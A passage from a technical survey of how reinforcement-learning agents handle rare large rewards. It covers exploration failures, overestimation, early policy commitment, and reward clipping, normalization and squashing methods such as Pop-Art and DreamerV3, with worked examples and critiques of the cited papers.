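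Random exploration helps only a little. An agent that chooses at random on one step in ten tries the abandoned option on one step in 20. It needs about 2,000 steps to find the next prize, and then stays with that option for another 35 tries or so. In the long run it picks the better option only about 7% of the time. A smaller learning rate helps more. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate for the rare-prize option has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.6. At 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the estimate is very unlikely to fall below 1, but the agent needs on the order of 10,000 tries to learn the value.

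### Retreat from variance

An agent that gives all past rewards equal weight, instead of using a constant learning rate, can also come to avoid noisy options. Haupt and Narayanan proved this in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) for ε-greedy, a standard rule that chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the highest average reward so far. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so a risk-neutral algorithm would end up choosing each about half the time. Under ε-greedy, the probability of choosing the constant option approaches 1, even though the agent has no risk-averse objective.

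This happens because the noisy lever's average changes much faster when it is above 0 than when it is below. At ε = 0.01, the agent pulls the lever on nearly every step while the average is above 0, so ten pulls take about ten steps. While the average is below 0, the agent pulls the lever only when it explores, so ten pulls take about 2,000 steps.

The proof uses the fact that the sum of the noisy lever's rewards is a random walk. As time passes, the walk's last crossing of zero gets further in the past. If the sum is positive now, the walk has moved at almost every time step since that crossing without returning to zero. The chance of that over $n$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or 0.6% for 10,000 steps, so the sum is almost certainly negative.

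The theorem assumes that ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that the agent explores infinitely often. It also assumes that one of the best options has a constant reward, the other options have symmetric distributions, and no distribution has heavier tails than a normal one. The retreat therefore doesn't require heavy tails. In simulations with 100 runs each, Haupt and Narayanan found the same behavior with skewed rewards. When the safest option was also slightly noisy, the agents still favored it, but no longer exclusively.

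If the noisy option has the higher mean, ε-greedy eventually finds it. In one simulation, however, the agent chose a constant reward of 0 for a long time over an option with rewards uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.2. The simulations used $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, which meets the theorem's conditions but gives only about 14 random choices in the first million steps. An agent that has settled on the steady option would try the rare prize about seven times in that period, and would need more than $10^{86}$ steps to try it 100 times.

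One of two corrections that Haupt and Narayanan propose divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. If that probability is $\pi$, the average squared step of the sum is $\pi \cdot r^2/\pi = r^2$ whatever $\pi$ is, so the walk moves equally fast on both sides of zero. Dividing by $\pi$ itself would remove the bias from the estimate, but in simulations it made the agent risk-seeking. The proof for the square-root version covers only two options with mean 0, one of them constant, and an ε that falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. In simulations, this version failed when $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ and when there was a third option.

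The other correction adds a bonus of $\rho\sqrt{\log t / N}$ to the average of an option with $N$ tries, much like the upper confidence bounds of bandit theory. It works for any number of options, provided $\rho$ is large enough. A value of 2 was enough for rewards of about 1 in size. In the running example it would lead the agent to try a prize-less option only about 55 times in a million steps, and the chance of no prize in 55 tries is 58%. The bonus has to grow with the spread of the rewards. (Some deep agents derive a bonus from a predicted distribution of returns.)

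Optimistic exploration can also fail when observing a reward carries a penalty. In the experiments of *Beyond Optimism* (2024), agents had to take a penalized action, such as pushing a button, to observe their rewards. Agents with optimistic estimates or confidence bounds rarely did so, and they settled on worse policies than an agent that deliberately visited every state and action.

### The boring areas trap

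Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar retreat in Q-learning, which they call the boring areas trap. A boring area is a set of states or actions whose rewards have a low mean and low variance. An agent enters it after a run of bad luck elsewhere. Without exploring, the agent can leave only after a "complementary error", a run of bad rewards in the boring area that pushes the area's estimated value below that of the better option. Such a run is less likely when the area's rewards vary less.

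In the main demonstration, the left lever always gives a reward of 0, while the right lever's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. All 100 Q-learning agents started with the correct preference for the right lever, but eventually moved to the left lever and stayed there. *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) reports the same result.

This is hard to reconcile with the published update rule. At the stated learning rate of 0.05 and discount factor of 0.95, the right lever's estimate should vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it should almost never fall below 0, where the left lever's estimate starts. Exploration can raise the left estimate to about 19, because both levers lead back to the same state, but each further pull of the left lever would lower it again, and the agent would soon return to the right lever. An unstated detail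 of the code probably explains the difference.

A second run used more plausible settings. Rewards from the right lever had a standard deviation of 7, the learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9. With these settings, the estimate for the right lever varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 5, so it is quite likely to fall below 0. The agent entered the trap at episode 40. The left lever was slightly noisy in this run, and the agent got out at episode 320.

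The proposed remedy adds noise to the boring rewards. The agent groups its experiences by the size of the updates they cause, measures the spread $S_b$ of the rewards in each group $b$, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{S_{\max}^2 - S_b^2}$, where $S_{\max}$ is the largest group spread. This gives all groups the same spread without changing their means. The 2021 version uses the reward-prediction error of a set of small networks to decide where to add noise. With the noise, most of the 100 agents chose the right lever.

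Noise also moves the agent off the steady option in the running example, but for a questionable reason. If the steady option's rewards have a standard deviation of 20, its estimate soon drops below 0. The rare-prize option's estimate can't drop below 0 because its rewards are never negative, so a greedy agent stays with that option permanently. It would do so even if the prize were 50 and the rare-prize option's mean reward only 0.5.

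Vivanti and colleagues also tried the method on a deep Q-network that steers a car in a driving simulator. Adaptive noise lengthened the drives and uniform noise shortened them. This is weak evidence about deep agents in general, because the paper plots only one smoothed curve for each method and measures the longest of the last 20 drives, which a single good run can raise.

They also argue that the critic itself steers the agent toward boring areas, because constant rewards are the easiest to predict. They are right about which rewards are easiest to predict. With correct values, the mean squared prediction error equals the variance of the reward, which is 0 for the steady option and 396 for the rare prize. The critic's loss can therefore fall while the agent's behavior gets worse. But the bandit experiment shows only that the losses differ. A gradient step on the critic reduces the error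 on data the agent already has and is not computed from how the new estimates will change later data, so it does not directly push the agent toward boring areas.

### Overestimation from the maximum

Noise can also push estimates up. Q-learning values the next state at the highest of its action estimates there, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. When the estimates are noisy, this maximum is too high on average because it tends to pick one with a positive error. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the effect with a simulated game of roulette. The agent has 170 ways to bet a dollar, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and one action that ends the game with a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated all 171 actions, Q-learning valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67.

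The overestimate persists because every bet leads back to the same table, so any error that all bets share enters each update's target through the maximum, multiplied by 0.95. With a learning rate of $1/n$, the $n$-th update therefore removes only a fraction $0.05/n$ of that error, and more than half of an initial error remains after 100,000 updates. With a learning rate of $1/n^{0.8}$, only about a tenth remains. Q-learning's values were indeed lower with this rate, at about \$9.60, but still far too high.

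Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values and updates one at random after each experience. To update table A, it picks the action with the highest value in A but uses B's value for that action. B's values come from different experiences, so a lucky error in A does not inflate the estimate. In roulette, the estimates came close to the true values much sooner than with ordinary Q-learning. The method tends to underestimate instead, because the action with the highest value in A may not be the best one, and B's value for it is then too low on average. It also halves the data per table. After 100 tries of the rare-prize option, a given table has recorded no prize 61% of the time, compared with 37% when there is only one table.

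An agent can behave better without estimating values much more accurately. In a small grid world with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate.

Roulette is unusually prone to overestimation because it has many nearly equal actions and the agent updates its estimates for all of them. Van Hasselt points out that an agent that chooses its own actions tries overestimated ones more often, which corrects some of the error. Underestimated actions don't get this correction, so an agent that explores little and learns only about the actions it chooses is more likely to avoid actions it has underestimated. Overestimation is the more likely problem when the agent builds its targets by taking a maximum over many noisy values.

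### Early commitment in policy gradients

A single large return can make a policy-gradient agent choose the same option almost every time. Suppose the agent has one parameter, $\theta$, the log-odds of choosing the rare-prize option. It starts with even odds, a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 1.5, the average of the two options' mean rewards. One prize of 200 adds $0.1 \times 198.5 \times 0.5 \approx 9.9$ to $\theta$, and the probability of choosing the steady option drops to about 1 in 20,000.

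An early prize helps the agent here only because the rare-prize option is the better one. If the same prize came only once in 400 tries, that option would be worse, with a mean of 0.5, but an early prize would have almost the same effect. Correcting the mistake would take about 400,000 steps at the average rate, because the gradient shrinks along with the probability of the neglected option. Agents that find no prize early on drift toward the other option. In the original problem, about 45% of agents have still found no prize after 10,000 steps, and they choose the rare-prize option about once in 1,000 steps.

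Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that agents can commit early to an action even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They used the natural policy gradient, which in effect divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. In one test, a good arm always paid 1, a bad arm always paid 0, and the baseline was fixed at −1. This gave the bad arm a positive advantage, so each pull of it made another more likely. The share of agents that ended up on the bad arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%, in 100 runs per setting.

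A well-chosen baseline reduces variance and also helps the policy find the best action. With three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that gave the updates the same variance, one above and one below the variance-minimizing baseline. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, while some with the lower one settled on the arm that paid 0.7. Even the variance-minimizing baseline sometimes led to the wrong arm. The usual choice, the policy's own expected reward, did well, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that it can guarantee convergence to the best policy. That analysis assumes fixed rewards of at most 1, so it does not cover a lucky return of 200.

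The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was furthest away. Low baselines made policies nearly deterministic too early, and with the lowest baseline the agent reached no goal. The experiment used exact action values, so the results were not affected by errors in a learned critic.

Chung and colleagues address this by collecting data with a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and reweighting the updates accordingly. They prove convergence for bounded random rewards if the smallest action probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. Haupt and Narayanan's square-root correction, which is part of a different algorithm, needs the same minimum exploration. Over a million steps, an exploration rate of $t^{-0.4}$ gives about 6,600 random choices, compared with 14 for a rate of $1/t$.

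### Making rare events common in a simulator

If an agent sees too few large rewards, a designer with a simulator can make them occur more often. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events such as network failures, which happen with a known small probability whatever the agent does. Their algorithm simulates these events more often and multiplies each sample by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one, so the average stays correct.

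If the simulator gives the prize of 200 on half of all tries, each prize gets a weight of 0.02 and counts as 4. The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation falls from 20 to 2. The standard error then reaches half the difference between the two options after 16 tries instead of about 1,600. However, the method depends on knowing the prize's true probability. If the designer overstates it by a factor of two, the estimated mean doubles.

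Frank and colleagues adjust the simulated frequency of rare events during training, in proportion to how much those events contribute to the value. They tested this on random ten-state processes with ordinary rewards of about 1 and a rare event that occurred once in 1,000 steps and gave a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary TD learning was given 2,300 real steps for every step of the new method and still had larger errors. In a second test, a policy maintained a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm raised the simulated rate to about one failure per link every 54 days, and its estimates converged much faster than those of TD learning. The policy was fixed in both tests, so the results concern prediction and not the choice of actions.

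TD learning can also be useful without a special simulator. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares it favorably with direct averaging of outcomes. TD learning can reuse what it has learned about an intermediate state, whichever path led there. This does not help in the running example, where the prize arrives in a single step and there are no intermediate states.

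### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward of an endless task leaves the best policy unchanged, because it shifts every optimal value by $b/(1-\gamma)$. It can still change what the agent explores. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, point out that a value network usually starts with outputs near 0. If $b$ is negative, familiar actions soon have negative values and untried ones look better, while a positive $b$ makes familiar actions look better. Adding $b$ is equivalent to starting every estimate at a different value.

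In the running example, a greedy agent that starts both estimates at 0 and receives its first reward from the steady option never tries the rare-prize option. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the agent tries the rare-prize option at least 7 times before abandoning it. If we subtract 200, it tries at least 51 times, but 60% of agents still find no prize. This extra exploration fades as the estimates adjust, whereas a confidence bonus keeps growing for neglected options.

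Sun and colleagues tested shifting rewards both up and down. In a maze, a negative shift beat bonuses based on visit counts. In simulated robot control, an agent with three critics and shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 beat the standard algorithm TD3 in all five tasks. Positive shifts improved learning from fixed logs, where caution about untested actions is useful, and negative shifts made it worse. They also examined random network distillation, a method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar states. Because the bonus is positive, it acts as a positive shift at first, and it made a deep Q-network explore worse than with no bonus. When a constant was subtracted from the bonus, the network explored better than with no bonus.

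In tasks that end, a penalty on every step also rewards finishing early, so it can change the best policy. In a maze, this incentive matches the goal and may account for some of the improvement. In a game where survival is valuable, the same incentive could teach the agent to lose quickly.

### When exploration should never stop

So far, continued exploration has been a cost that a good agent eventually avoids. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe a problem in which stopping is always a mistake. The agent guesses the beginning of an endless hidden sequence of positive whole numbers. It may guess as many numbers $k$ as it likes, and its reward is

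$$\alpha^k \ \text{ if all } k \text{ are right}, \qquad -\frac{\alpha+1}{\tau-1}\,\alpha^{k-1} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Each number follows a geometric distribution with mean $\tau$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\tau = 4$, a correct guess of length $k$ gives a reward of $2^k$ and a wrong one gives $-2^{k-1}$. The best guess for the next number is right with probability 1/4, no matter how many earlier guesses failed.

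Let $u$ be the reward for repeating the longest known answer. Finding the next number takes three wrong guesses and one right one on average, for a total reward of $-3u + 2u = -u$. An agent that only explores therefore loses reward on every number, and the loss doubles each time. Repeating the known answer for those four steps would have earned $4u$, so searching leaves the agent $5u$ behind. Every later step then earns an extra $u$, which makes up the difference after five steps. Because this holds at every length, the agent never reaches a point where it should stop searching for the next number.

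Arumugam and colleagues prove that neither exploring forever nor eventually stopping for good can be optimal. Since total rewards may be infinite, they compare policies by which one stays ahead in the long run. They also state that for every finite horizon, some constant mix of exploring and repeating the best answer is optimal, but this can be true only among agents that ignore the time left. Over 20 steps, exploring for the first 15 and repeating the best answer for the last 5 yields an average total reward of about 115, while an even mix throughout yields about 29. Their conjecture that an even split is best for long horizons also looks doubtful, because over 100 steps an agent that explores 70% of the time has a far higher mean reward than one that explores half the time.

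The argument depends on infinitely many options as well as unbounded rewards. The paper's only simulation reduces the task to the first two digits of π, with 100 possible answers, so it does not test the theorems. The paper suggests language models as a practical case, since a better answer to a given prompt may always exist. If answer scores have a maximum, the case for exploring weakens as the model approaches it.

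### From toy problems to large agents

Overestimation has the best support outside toy problems. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted the 2010 Double Q-learning method to deep Q-networks. Their Double DQN trains only one network and uses a delayed copy of it as the second estimator, so the two estimators are far from independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, went back to two learned value functions and tested them on 57 Atari games, five runs per game. They measured overestimation as the gap between predicted values and the returns the agent then achieved.

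Double DQN still overestimated the most. Using two output layers on a shared network reduced the overestimation slightly but consistently, while using two separate networks usually led to underestimation. Both versions scored higher than Double DQN overall. The shared network had a slightly higher median score than the separate networks despite its larger overestimates, so less overestimation does not necessarily mean better play. Nagarajan and colleagues used the games' rewards as they are, so their results do not show how the error depends on the size or rarity of a reward.

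Results on retreat and early commitment are harder to extend to large agents. The Atari agents keep ε at 0.01 after the initial phase, so the theorem about vanishing exploration does not apply to them. With 18 possible actions, however, random exploration picks any particular action only once in 1,800 steps on average. The agents also store their experiences and train on each about eight times on average, so a single prize affects the network repeatedly. Because the network shares weights, the prize may also encourage useful exploration elsewhere or inflate unrelated values. A two-option problem can show that a mechanism exists and which settings make it worse, but it can't be used to estimate how often that mechanism determines the outcome in a deep network.

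## Benchmark experiments: clipping, normalizing and squashing rewards

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the original deep Q-network (DQN) on a variety of Atari games with the same training settings. Reward sizes vary widely between games. No reward in Pong exceeds 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can give 1,600. DQN therefore clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. Clipping made training stable enough that later Atari agents kept using it for years, but it also changed the agent's goal.

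### Clipping turns a score into a count

A deep Q-network can diverge when its training targets vary too much, because the network has limited capacity and takes only a few noisy gradient steps toward each set of targets. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) gives this as the reason for clipping rewards. Clipping puts the same limit on returns in every game.

Most nonzero Atari rewards lie outside the clipping interval. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that an agent trained on clipped rewards therefore maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. In Bowling, for example, the agent gets the same reward for knocking down one pin as for knocking down all ten.

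Clipping leaves the steady option's mean at 1 but cuts the rare prize from 200 to 1. The rare-prize option, which was better, now has a mean of 0.01 instead of 2, a hundredth of the steady option's. In the toy problems, agents often abandoned the rare prize because they had too little data, and more exploration would have helped. It wouldn't help here, because even an agent with perfect knowledge of the clipped rewards picks the steady option.

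DQN also clipped its TD errors to the same interval, and that alone would reverse the preference. Suppose the agent sees the raw prize of 200 and its current estimate is $m$, between 0 and 1. On 99 tries in 100 it gets nothing, and the error is $-m$. On the remaining try the error is nearly 200, but clipping reduces it to 1. The estimate settles where the two balance, at $0.99\,m = 0.01$, so it is about 0.01 again. A Huber loss with a fixed threshold of 1, which many Q-learning agents use, has the same effect, so an agent trained on unclipped rewards may still be clipping them in effect.

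*IMPALA* (2018), which introduced a distributed actor-critic agent of that name, clipped single-task rewards to [−1, 1] but used a different rule for DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments:

$$0.3 \cdot \min(\tanh r,\, 0) + 5.0 \cdot \max(\tanh r,\, 0)$$

The hyperbolic tangent levels off at −1 and 1, so no gain counts for more than 5 and no loss for more than 0.3. The paper calls this "optimistic asymmetric clipping". An agent under this rule accepts a bet to win or lose 1 if its chance of winning is above 5.7%, although the true break-even point is 50%. This may well help an agent that would otherwise learn to stand still to avoid penalties. It doesn't make the agent favor the rare prize, because the curve is already nearly flat at 200. Under the rule, the steady option is worth 3.8 and the rare-prize option is worth 0.05.

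### Pop-Art: adapting the scale without disturbing the critic

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to give the agent its true rewards back. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and the second moment $\nu$ of the critic's targets $Y_t$, which are rewards plus discounted next values:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2$$

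The network learns to predict the normalized target $(Y_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, and the agent converts the prediction back to the original units with $\sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b) + \mu$. Here $h(x)$ is the input to the network's last layer, and $w$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and bias.

This creates a new difficulty. When $\sigma$ doubles, every value the agent reads from the network doubles in its distance from $\mu$, including values that were already right. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

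$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

Substituting these into the formula for the value gives exactly the old output for every input. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

The agent updates its statistics before it learns from a target, and this puts a ceiling on the normalized target. Let $d = Y_t - \mu_{t-1}$ be the distance of the new target from the old mean. The update moves the mean toward the target, which leaves a distance of $(1-\beta)d$, and raises the variance to $(1-\beta)(\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta d^2)$. Hence

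$$\left(\frac{Y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 = \frac{(1-\beta)\,d^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta d^2} \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

No normalized target can exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size, which is just under 100 at $\beta = 10^{-4}$. This bound holds for any distribution, even if the rewards have infinite variance.

A ceiling of 100 is still high. Suppose an agent has tried both options equally often without finding a prize, so that half its rewards were 0 and half were 1. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The first prize would be 399 when normalized with these statistics, and it is 97 after they are updated to include it. A larger $\beta$ lowers the ceiling but makes the statistics fluctuate more with recent rewards. Normalization also does not make the better option easier to identify. After many prizes $\sigma$ settles near 14, and the difference of 1 between the two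 means shrinks to 0.07 in normalized units. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the agent needs as many tries as it would without normalization.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a regression problem. A small network had to read binary numbers below 1,024, but every thousandth example was the number 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate because of these outliers, so it hardly learned the ordinary numbers. Normalization without the output-preserving step learned faster but made large errors on ordinary numbers after each outlier. Pop-Art did much better than both, at a $\beta$ of about 0.32, for which the ceiling is only 1.5. But the network could recognize the outlier from its input, which no choice of statistics makes possible when a prize is random.

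"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compared the gradient sizes of three versions of the Double DQN agent on 57 Atari games, taking the median over training for each game. With raw rewards, the medians for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, too wide a range for any single learning rate to suit. With clipped rewards, they still spanned almost four orders of magnitude because games differ in how often they give rewards. With Pop-Art on raw rewards, they spanned less than two, from roughly 1 to 20, a range that many learning rates could suit.

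Pop-Art improved scores much less than it improved gradients. After 200 million frames, it did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Its median difference from clipping in human-normalized score was +0.4% and its mean difference was +34%, with large gains in some games and large losses in others.

### One network, 57 games

Scale matters more when a single network learns several tasks, because the task with the largest returns dominates the updates to the shared weights. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one IMPALA agent on all 57 Atari games at once. They gave the critic one output per game, each with its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and divided each game's policy updates by that game's $\sigma$. The policy had to identify the game from the screen.

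| Median human-normalized score | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With raw rewards, the baseline's median stayed flat throughout training, so it learned nothing on at least half the games. A second baseline had the separate critic outputs but no normalization, and it did slightly worse than the first, which rules out extra network capacity as the explanation. The learned statistics show a large imbalance between games, with a mean target that exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling.

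This is the strongest evidence for normalization on any of these benchmarks, and it concerns interference between tasks more than outliers within a single task. The agent applied each update before adjusting its statistics, so the bound on normalized targets did not protect it from a sudden outlier. Hessel and colleagues write that the safer order, adjusting the statistics first, wasn't necessary. They also averaged the targets over each stretch of 100 steps before updating the statistics, and tuned the learning rate and other settings automatically during training.

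Dividing each game's rewards by its own $\sigma$ also changes the agent's objective, because it makes all the games count about equally. To maximize total raw points, the agent should instead spend its capacity on the games that give the most points. Equal weighting suits the benchmark, but a company that wants to maximize total profit would be mistaken to normalize each product's profit this way.

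### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues looked for a divisor without settings to tune. They leave the rewards and values alone and divide each TD error by $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{V}[R] + \mathbb{V}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance, $R$ the reward and $G$ the return. The discount factor has a variance because it is set to 0 on the last step of an episode. Schaul and colleagues derive the formula by splitting the TD error into the reward, the change in value and a small remainder, and treating these parts as independent. They then replace values with returns, which is reasonable early in training, and drop the terms that matter least.

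The second term captures variation in returns that the variance of rewards misses. In an undiscounted game that lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 at each, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero, so an agent could not divide by it. But the return falls from 100 to 1 over the episode, and the critic has to learn when the episode will end. The formula gives $\sigma \approx 5.8$ for this game.

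To handle the start of training, the agent divides by the largest of three numbers: $\sigma$ itself, the value of the same formula on the current batch, and the noise level of the untrained critic (about 0.01). The batch value accounts for a first large reward that the long-run statistics don't yet include.

In a test on 57 games with one run each, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value output, probably mainly because the Adam optimizer already rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Scaling greatly improved a version with ten outputs, one for each of five discount factors with and without reward clipping. Without scaling, this version was hardly better than the single-output agent. Pop-Art came close to return-based scaling in this setup except in median score, where it was far behind. As in the multi-task experiment, the benefit came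 from balancing several learning targets in one network.

The two methods also differ in how long past data affects their scale. In Asterix the score counter has six digits and returns to zero at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly on this game, which Schaul and colleagues attribute to how quickly it adapts its scale. At $\beta = 10^{-4}$, one such reward would raise $\sigma$ to about 10,000. If the targets normally varied by about 100, the outlier would still account for half the variance some 92,000 targets later, and until then ordinary differences between targets would be scaled down to a fraction of their usual size. Return-based scaling averages over all the agent's past data, so a single reset in 100 million steps adds only about 100 to the standard deviation, and training stayed stable. However, this averaging also makes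 the scale slow to adjust when the agent moves permanently into a part of a game with larger rewards.

### Squashing values with a square root

Pohlen and colleagues kept the raw rewards and compressed the values instead. Their agent learns $h(Q)$ in place of $Q$, with

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

To build a target, the agent undoes the transform on the next state's value, discounts it, adds the reward and applies the transform again:

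$$h\!\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(Q(s',a')\big)\right)$$

The function $h$ turns a return of 10,000 into 199 and a return of 1 into 0.42. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem the learned values converge to $h(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ are the true optimal values. Because $h$ is strictly increasing, the best action still has the highest learned value.

The proof fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the critic then averages squashed values. A reward of 200 becomes 15.2, so one such prize in 100 tries gives the rare-prize option an average of 0.15. The steady option averages 0.42, so the agent prefers it. In ordinary units, the rare-prize option looks like a sure reward of 0.32. A concave curve makes the agent risk-averse toward gains, just as diminishing returns to money lead a person to turn down some favorable bets. The Huber loss in Pohlen and colleagues'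 agent lowers the estimate further, but the agent also replays surprising experiences more often, which raises it.

They prove convergence for stochastic problems only if the discount factor is below $1/(L_h L_{h^{-1}})$, where $L_h$ and $L_{h^{-1}}$ are the steepest slopes of $h$ and its inverse. These are 0.51 and 100, so the theorem covers discount factors up to about 0.02, while the agent used 0.999. Even within that range, the values need not converge to $h(Q^*)$.

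The full agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. In tests on six games, the agent remained stable without the transform but scored significantly worse. A separate component, a penalty on updates that change the value estimate of the next state, kept it from collapsing. In another comparison, replacing the transform with Pop-Art also lowered scores significantly. Pohlen and colleagues suspect this was because their demonstrations contained highly rewarding states from the first batch on, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted.

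Atari is an easy test for this transform. The games are deterministic unless experimenters add randomness, so the benchmark is close to the only case where the theorem guarantees the right order.

### DreamerV3: logarithmic bins, ordinary averages

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). They used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, with rewards that differ by orders of magnitude.

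The agent uses a logarithmic curve that also accepts negative numbers, $\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$. If the critic learned the average of symlog returns, it would undervalue the rare prize even more than the square root does. The prize becomes 5.3 and the option's average 0.053, which converts back to a sure reward of 0.05. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), which applied these techniques to the standard algorithm PPO, includes one such setup, in which the bins described next are switched off and the critic fits symlog returns by squared error.

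DreamerV3 avoids the problem by predicting probabilities. Its reward predictor and critic assign probabilities to bins placed from $\operatorname{symexp}(-20)$ to $\operatorname{symexp}(20)$, or about minus to plus 485 million, where symexp is the inverse of symlog. A categorical critic with a narrow fixed range would cut off large returns. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the ends. The training target for an observed return puts weight on the bins on either side of it, so that their weighted average equals the return. For example, if the bins are at symexp of whole numbers, a return of 200 falls between the bins at 147 and 402, which get weights of about 0.79 and 0.21.

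For the rare-prize option, a well-trained predictor puts probability 0.99 on the bin at 0 and 0.01 on the pair of bins around 200. The agent multiplies each probability by the bin's position in original units and adds the results to get 2, which preserves the order of the two options. The gradients are also small, and no larger for a return of 200 million than for a return of 2, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, and an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

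The outermost bins represent such large values that a stray probability of one in a billion on the top bin adds about 0.5 to the predicted value. Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialized critics predicted large rewards and delayed learning, so they initialize the last layer to zero. All bins then have equal probability, and because their positions are symmetric around zero, the initial prediction is exactly zero.

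The policy update uses an advantage in the original reward units, so the advantage has to be scaled separately. DreamerV3 divides it by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a moving average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in a batch. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because a single episode with an exceptional return would widen the range from minimum to maximum and shrink all the other advantages.

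A prize that arrives once in 100 tries lies above the 95th percentile, so it doesn't affect $S$. If the agent's returns are 0, 1 and an occasional 200, $S$ is at most 1 and the divisor stays at 1. The prize enters the policy update at nearly its full size, about 200 times that of an ordinary reward. If the prize came on 6 tries in 100, the 95th percentile would be 200, and the same prize would count as about 1. In both cases the agent divides all advantages by the same number, so the better option on average stays the same. But in the first case the agent risks committing early to a lucky action, as toy policy-gradient agents did.

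DreamerV3's world model may reduce this effect, because the policy learns from predicted rewards. If nothing on the screen reveals whether a try will win, the best prediction is 2 every time, so the policy never encounters the outlier. If the screen does show a win, the imagined experience contains rare rewards of 200, as the real experience does.

The divisor has a lower limit of 1 to handle tasks with sparse rewards. In such tasks, almost all returns may be close to zero, and dividing by their tiny spread would amplify the critic's errors until they outweighed the exploration bonus. Schaul and colleagues give the same warning about dividing by the spread of TD errors, which shrinks as the critic improves. However, the limit makes the agent's behavior depend on the units of reward. If a designer makes all the rewards in a task a thousand times smaller, DreamerV3 does not scale them up, so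 the exploration bonus counts for more relative to the rewards.

Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. On average, return normalization and the logarithmic bins contributed more than any other technique except the loss that trains the world model to be predictable. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

### Normalizing and clipping advantages

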